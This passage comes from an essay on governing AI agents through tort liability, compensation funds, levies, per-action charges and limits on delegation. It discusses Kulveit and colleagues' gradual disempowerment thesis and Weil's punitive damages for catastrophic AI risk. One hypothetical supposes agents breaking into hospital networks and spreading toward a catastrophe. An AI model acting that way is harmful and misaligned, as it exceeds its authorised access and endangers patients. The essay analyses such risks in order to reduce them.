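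Hartzog doubts that public enforcement deters companies enough. State attorneys general have limited resources and limited power to obtain large fines, and Facebook's share price rose 2% after the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty. Hartzog concludes that only private lawsuits seem capable of meaningful deterrence in biometrics. But Meta switched off filters in Texas as well as Illinois, and only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law. Texas had sued Meta in early 2022, and Meta later agreed to pay $1.4 billion. Meta's response suggests that public enforcement can deter a large company when the state is willing to pursue a large case.

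### Compensation funds and levies

A fund can pay victims without requiring them to identify or sue anyone. Haykel describes two American examples financed by industry. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when the party responsible for a spill cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from that party.

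A similar fund for agents could cover small losses, untraceable losses and any others listed in its rules. It could also pay an institution to repair damage, as the oil fund pays for clean-up. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one for financial agents' unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. A minimum would keep administrative costs down, but it would exclude many of the small losses that liability already misses.

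Collecting the money from people who run local agents would be awkward. Several European countries have had a similar problem with home copying, which is too widespread and private for copyright owners to sue over. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment since 1965 and passes the proceeds to rights holders. A government could put a levy on graphics cards, although people who only play games would pay it too.

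Like an insurance pool with a flat fee, such a levy would not reward human sign-off. Haykel warns that a shared fund might even lead companies to take less care. To reward review at the invoicing firm, the levy would have to be about 60 cents for an unchecked invoice and 15 cents for a checked one. Someone would have to estimate the risk of each and verify the checking, as an insurer would.

Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, and expect that people will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems. That seems reasonable for a major accident involving a large company's model, which is their main concern, but it does not hold for the graphics card example. A levy could also compensate victims without matching each operator's risk, as long as it raised enough money.

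### When the defendants are thousands of small operators

Suppose that 1,000 small-business owners, instead of one firm, cause the $720,000 of overcharges. Each operator overcharges 24 customers a year by $30 each, for $720 of harm. Reviewing the invoices would cost each operator $240 a year and prevent $540 of that harm.

A class action no longer works well, because the victims would have to sue each operator separately for $720. American courts can also certify a class of defendants, but they rarely do, and these operators did not act together.

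Market-share liability would require the victims to sue many operators. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that a company with 10% of the DES market did not have a substantial share, so suing 100 of the 1,000 operators would probably not be enough. Operators would also lose almost all their incentive to review. If each paid a thousandth of the total damages, an operator that began reviewing would reduce the total by $540 but its own bill by only 54 cents.

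Public enforcement becomes expensive too. Investigating every operator at $5,000 each would cost $5 million. If the regulator investigated only ten a year, it would have to fine each one $72,000 to make the expected penalty match the harm, and many could not pay. It would do better to look for a common cause, such as a faulty billing skill they had all installed, and act against its supplier.

Fixed damages remain useful when customers know who overcharged them. If the law set the sum at $600 and one customer in twenty claimed it, each operator would expect to pay $720 a year. Review would then cost $240 and save $540. Customers could bring these claims in a small-claims court without a lawyer. If all 24 claimed, the operator would owe $14,400, far too much for the harm but much less than a class action can cost a large company. A cap on each operator's total payments would limit that risk,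 but a cap set too low would remove the incentive to review.

When victims cannot identify an operator, or when thousands of agents together cause a loss, a compensation fund is the only one of these tools likely to pay them. It can pay regardless of how many operators there are, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to keep a human reviewer.

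## Liability for outcomes compared with limits on delegation

Class actions, fines and compensation funds all start from a loss, even when thousands of people share it. But some of those who want humans to stay in charge fear that people will lose control of important decisions even if agents make them well and nobody suffers a loss that a court or fund could measure.

### Losing influence without an accident

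*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this worry. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they have always needed human labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. If AI did most of that work, the government would need its citizens less. Consumers would lose influence too, because most people get their spending money from work. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

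A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't. Companies that automate can spend their profits on influencing politics and culture, which weakens political and cultural restraints on them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift toward either outcome while every AI system does what its user asked.

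Suppose 300 employers in a city let agents shortlist job applicants, and the agents choose at least as well as the managers did. After a few years, hardly anyone in the city decides who gets an interview, and applicants write their applications mainly for the agents. If the employers later want to change what counts as a good applicant, few of their staff will have the experience to do it. Yet no applicant has a claim, however many shortlists the agents produce, because each shortlist was sound and each employer was free to choose its own method.

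Human sign-off would not necessarily stop the drift, because a manager who approves every shortlist without reading it has no more influence than one who never sees it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, which they expect to be too fast, large in scale and complex.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a theory about the future, and it may underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course, so Jedlička expects conflict and reversals instead of a steady drift. The objection is fair insofar as the argument can make the drift sound inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the drift and coordinate to stop it, and they are doubtful because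 the same pressures would weaken the institutions people would use. Legal limits on delegation would also be one form of the resistance that Jedlička predicts, so the objection gives little reason to do without them.

### How much strict liability reduces the number of decisions

Defenders of liability can reasonably reply that strict liability affects how much people do as well as how carefully they do it, so it should reduce the number of unsupervised decisions even without limiting delegation directly. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) shows that people expand a risky activity until the benefit of doing a little more equals the expected harm multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. An operator with limited assets would therefore stop adding unsupervised actions when the value of one more fell to its expected liability, *q* × *p*₀ × min(*H*, *A*), which works like a price.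 For the payments agent, which errs once in 5,000 payments and costs a stranger $30,000 with each error, this price varies greatly with the chance of a lawsuit, *q*, and the operator's assets, *A*.

| Situation | Price of one unreviewed payment |
|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm | $6.00 |
| Victims collect at most $10,000 each | $2.00 |
| One victim in 20 makes the firm pay | $0.30 |
| Errors are 100 times rarer, firm pays for all harm | $0.06 |
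| Errors are 100 times rarer, one victim in 20 makes the firm pay | $0.003 |
| The agent makes no errors | $0 |

At $6, the firm would give up any payment worth less than that to it, but at six cents it would give up almost none. Liability therefore restrains unreliable agents most and has almost no effect on very reliable ones, which is appropriate if the aim is to prevent accidents. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because machines become better and cheaper than people, so the cost of liability would fall as that risk grows.

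Insurance can remove liability's deterrent effect even sooner. If AI insurers set premiums by revenue or industry, as Schwarcz and Wolff found cyber insurers mostly do, an operator will pay the same premium for ten unsupervised actions as for 10,000, so liability will not raise the operator's costs for each additional action.

Courts are unlikely to fill the gap by treating lost influence itself as a harm. Gabriel Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that it cannot realistically deal with structural harms or harms caused very indirectly. Weil's example is AI-generated election misinformation, which is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. The 300 employers' shortlists would be an even harder case because nothing in them is false.

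### When regulation works better than liability

A legislature could regulate the delegation itself, for example by requiring a person to approve certain actions whether or not they cause harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
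- whether those who cause harm can pay for it
- whether they are likely to face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to administer

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over limits on delegation, because an operator knows which accounts its agent can reach and what the agent is for, while a regulator would have to write one rule for many different set-ups. Suppose two payments firms differ only in that an error costs $30,000 at the first and $3,000 at the second. Reviewing a payment costs $2 and prevents $4.50 of expected harm at the first firm but only 45 cents at the second. If both are fully liable, the first reviews its payments and the second doesn't, for a net gain of $25,000 a month. A regulator that cannot tell the firms apart does best by requiring both to review, which gains $25,000 a month at the first firm but wastes $15,500 at the second.

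The regulator's clumsy rule still does better than weak liability. If victims make the firms pay for only 40% of errors, neither firm reviews anything and the gain is zero, whereas the rule gains $9,500. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, proves more generally that regulation is better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely enough, defendants are poor enough, or the people it applies to pose similar enough risks.

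Authorities can also know things that operators don't. In an extension of the model, part of the risk is common to everyone and only the regulator knows its size. A malicious add-on installed by thousands of people would be an example, because a security agency may learn of it long before a typical user does. A rule against that add-on would help even careful operators.

Some people's limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to liability, since a hobbyist with $5,000 can switch on an approval prompt as easily as a rich firm can. However, fines for breaking the rule have the same weakness as damages, because someone without money can't pay either. The government may need other sanctions, such as taking away a professional licence.

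The chance of escaping a lawsuit also normally favours regulation, but it does so much less for local AI agents than for factories. Shavell has in mind harms that are widely dispersed or hard to trace, such as pollution, where an inspector can visit the factory even if no victim can prove what made them ill. In the model, people have to meet the standard before they can carry on the activity. Nobody can ensure this on a private computer, because its privacy hides the operator from inspectors as well as from victims.

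Administrative costs are harder to weigh. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. But it spends that money only when someone has suffered harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that officials ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred. At the payments firm, a court would examine two errors a month, while an inspector would have to sample from 10,000 payments, nearly all of them correct. This saving is no advantage when the delegation is harmless, though, because liability saves money by never examining those decisions.

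In Shavell's model, it is best to combine liability with regulation unless one of them is perfect or nearly useless, and to set the regulatory standard lower than if regulation were used alone. For businesses that the state can identify, this might mean requiring sign-off only for large transfers and relying on strict liability for everything else. Regulation alone is best in the model when lawsuits are very unlikely or defendants are very poor. Many hobbyists fit this case, but their compliance would also be the hardest to check.

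### Penalties, charges and bonds

A government that wanted to limit delegation directly could attach a cost to it in several ways. The table compares them by what someone has to observe to enforce each one. It also includes Weil's punitive damages, which apply only after an accident.

| Instrument | What someone must observe | Can anyone observe it if everything runs locally? | Does it discourage harmless delegation? |
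|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing sign-off | The action, and that nobody approved it | Rarely, unless a bank or platform checks for approval | Yes |
| Charge per unsupervised action | The number of actions, and which ones nobody approved | Only for actions that pass through such a checkpoint | Yes |
| Bond posted in advance | Who runs an agent, and the event that forfeits the bond | Only if the operator needs a licence or an account | Only if missing sign-off forfeits it |
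| Damages for creating risk | Who faced the risk, and how large it was | Hardly ever, unless the operator's logs come to light | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | An accident, its operator and its link to a possible catastrophe | Sometimes, after the accident | No |

Measures that cover delegation even when it causes no harm require someone to monitor what agents do every day. Liability that applies only after an accident requires much less information, because the victim supplies some of it, but by design it doesn't cover decisions that go well.

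Skipping review saves the payments firm $20,000 a month. If inspectors checked one firm in 50 each month and always recognised missing sign-off, a fine would have to exceed $1 million to outweigh that saving. A small firm could not pay that much. A firm could also avoid the fine by having people sign off without reviewing anything, which would not give anyone more control.

A narrower rule can rely on the person affected by a decision to report it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. An applicant who is instantly refused has a reason to complain, so regulators need not watch every decision. But the rule has exceptions, including for explicit consent, and the regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activities. The rule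 also gives nobody a reason to complain when an agent chooses a supplier.

A charge on each unsupervised action has a clear advantage over liability because most people can pay a small amount for each risk they take, even if they could never pay for the accident. The payments firm with $10,000 cannot cover a $30,000 loss, but it can pay $6 before each unreviewed payment.

Shavell's 2010 paper finds that a charge works best when it is added to full liability and covers only the expected harm that escapes lawsuits. Suppose victims recover damages for 30% of the firm's errors. The charge on an unreviewed payment would be 70% of the $6 expected harm, or $4.20, and expected damages would add $1.80. If the authorities could tell which payments a person had reviewed, they would charge only $1.05 for those, and the firm would keep its reviewer. If they could only count payments, they would have to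 charge $4.20 for each. The firm would then make fewer payments but review none of them, because review would cost $2 and save only $1.35 in expected damages.

An agent's actions are hard to count. An agent can delete one file, or it can run one script that deletes 5,000, and a charge per action would encourage using the script. A model provider could at least count the tool requests that a hosted model makes. With a fully local system, only a bank or website that the agent uses could count any of its actions.

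It is also not known how large the charge should be if its purpose is to preserve human influence. The $6 is an estimate of accident losses. One more automated shortlist probably reduces human influence very little while most employers still use people to make theirs, but it might reduce it considerably once hardly any do. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that rising harm of this kind doesn't justify preferring a fixed cap, because the state can make the charge rise with the harm. A charge also lets the firms that would lose most by keeping a person in the decision pay to automate it. But the state would have to know how the harm rises with the total amount of automation across all operators, and Kulveit and colleagues list the relevant thresholds among their open research questions. With so little knowledge, a cap would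 also be a guess, but it would at least stop the total from passing a level that legislators had chosen.

An easier first step would be to measure delegation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Large companies could report both figures. Most hobbyists would not report theirs, but their agents are unlikely to make many decisions that matter to the wider economy.

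Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI-generated revenue progressively, partly to subsidise human participation. This proposal is in some tension with their warning about oil states. A government that came to depend on charges for unsupervised actions would lose money whenever people took decisions back from AI agents. Paying the proceeds directly to citizens, or using them to subsidise reviewers, would reduce that conflict of interest, but a later government could redirect the money.

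**Bonds.** An operator who posts a bond, as drillers do in Texas, loses it if a specified event occurs. If the event is an accident, the bond provides some money for victims but doesn't penalize delegation that causes no harm. If the event is a missing sign-off, the bond works like a fine paid in advance, which solves the problem of collecting the money, but someone still has to detect the violation.

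The low chance of detection also makes the bond expensive for honest operators. If one operator in 50 is checked each month, the bond would have to exceed $1 million, just like the fine. Borrowing that sum at 8% would cost about $6,700 a month. A fully liable payments firm with a reviewer makes only $5,000 a month from its agent, so the bond would drive out an operator who was doing what the government wanted. A company that guaranteed the bond for a fee might charge less, but only if it could find out whether the firm reviewed its payments.

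**Damages for creating risk.** Courts could also make operators compensate people they put at risk, even if no harm followed. Some American courts have moved slightly in this direction by letting people whom a company exposed to a toxic chemical recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill. For agents, the sums would usually be too small to justify a lawsuit. Each person exposed to an error in an unreviewed payment, for example, would have a claim worth about $6, and might never learn of the risk. Operators would also owe nothing for delegating a decision that put nobody at risk, however much influence people gave up as a result.

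### Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Some risks are so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for the resulting harm. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such catastrophes. Ordinary damages cannot deter them, because a large enough disaster may leave no solvent company to sue or functioning court to hear the case. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of danger.

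The calculation resembles the multiplier for victims who never sue, but it makes up for a disaster nobody could pay for. Suppose a company's agents have a one-in-10-million chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe, perhaps by spreading through hospital networks. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. Suppose they also have a one-in-100 chance each year of breaking into a single hospital's network and doing $50,000 of damage. After such a break-in, the court would award the hospital $50,000 in compensation and add $1 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages would cost the company $10,000 a year on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the goal as making developers and deployers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

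The court would need to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at one in a million and another at one in 100 million, the right award would be $10 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. The company might also learn to prevent small break-ins without making a large one any less likely. Weil would therefore tie the award to how much the precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but experts will dispute the size of that reduction too. In the example, the award is also 20 times the compensation, well above the ratio that *State Farm* normally allows.

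The proposal suits a large AI company much better than a hobbyist with a local agent, who could not pay the extra damages. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recognise that users may be judgment-proof and combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance for certain uses. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil in February, the required cover would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A premium based on capabilities would discourage people from using the most dangerous models, but it would not reward them for approving a model's actions unless the insurer could observe the approvals.

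Weil's method also needs warning shots, meaning smaller accidents before the large one, and Weil accepts that it would fail for catastrophes without them. Gradual disempowerment would be the clearest example, because the decisions that lead to it may all be correct. No hospital would have $50,000 of damage to sue over, so no court would have a case in which to award anything extra.

### The case against limiting delegation

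Limits on delegation can waste a lot of work. If the payments agent improves until it errs once in 500,000 payments, each $2 review prevents only 4.5 cents of harm. A rule that still required review of every payment would waste about $19,600 a month at this firm, or roughly $235 million a year across 1,000 similar firms. For some tasks, the reviewers would also make the results worse. Kulveit and colleagues accept that measures like these often sacrifice value, and that companies have more reason to evade them as that sacrifice grows. They also warn that countries with strict limits could fall behind countries without them, which would leave the most disempowered populations living in the most powerful economies. For these reasons, they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

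Limits on delegation also face a serious objection from personal freedom. People already leave decisions to accountants, assistants and spouses without explaining themselves to the government. Someone who has an agent sort their own email is still controlling their own affairs, and an agent may give a person with a disability control they did not have before. To enforce a sign-off rule at home, officials would need access to logs that can reveal a person's health and relationships. That intrusion is hard to justify when the decision affects only the person who delegated it.

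Restricting local agents could remove a possible remedy for disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with automated competitors. An agent on its user's own hardware seems a natural starting point, since no company can quietly change its model or instructions. If a person had to approve each action, the agent would lose much of the speed that makes it useful against a bank's or an employer's AI. Local agents are not yet trustworthy enough to act without approval, but a law that treated all unsupervised action as suspect would discourage people from building better ones.

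Limits on delegation are also hard to justify when the delegation has no victim. Many liberals agree with John Stuart Mill that the state may restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others. One employer's automated shortlist harms nobody, and if a legislature restricted it anyway, nobody could say how large the penalty should be or show afterwards that the restriction had done any good.

That objection is weaker when many people's choices together change an institution they share. Democracies ban the sale of votes, although a single sold vote almost never changes a result and both parties are content. The ban protects citizens' collective influence over their government, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. But officials run elections, know who may vote and need to restrict only one kind of transaction. Delegation to software, by contrast, happens in every office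 and many homes, and most of it doesn't affect who governs.

The comparison therefore supports limits on delegating public power much more than limits on private agents. A legislature could require a person to decide criminal sentences, benefit claims or the use of force, and to give reasons. Compliance would be easier to check than on a private computer because public bodies already keep records of who decided what. Weil also notes that liability has little influence on governments, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and officials respond more to political than financial pressure. A direct rule would have more effect on governments, provided officials had the time and authority to disagree with the machine.
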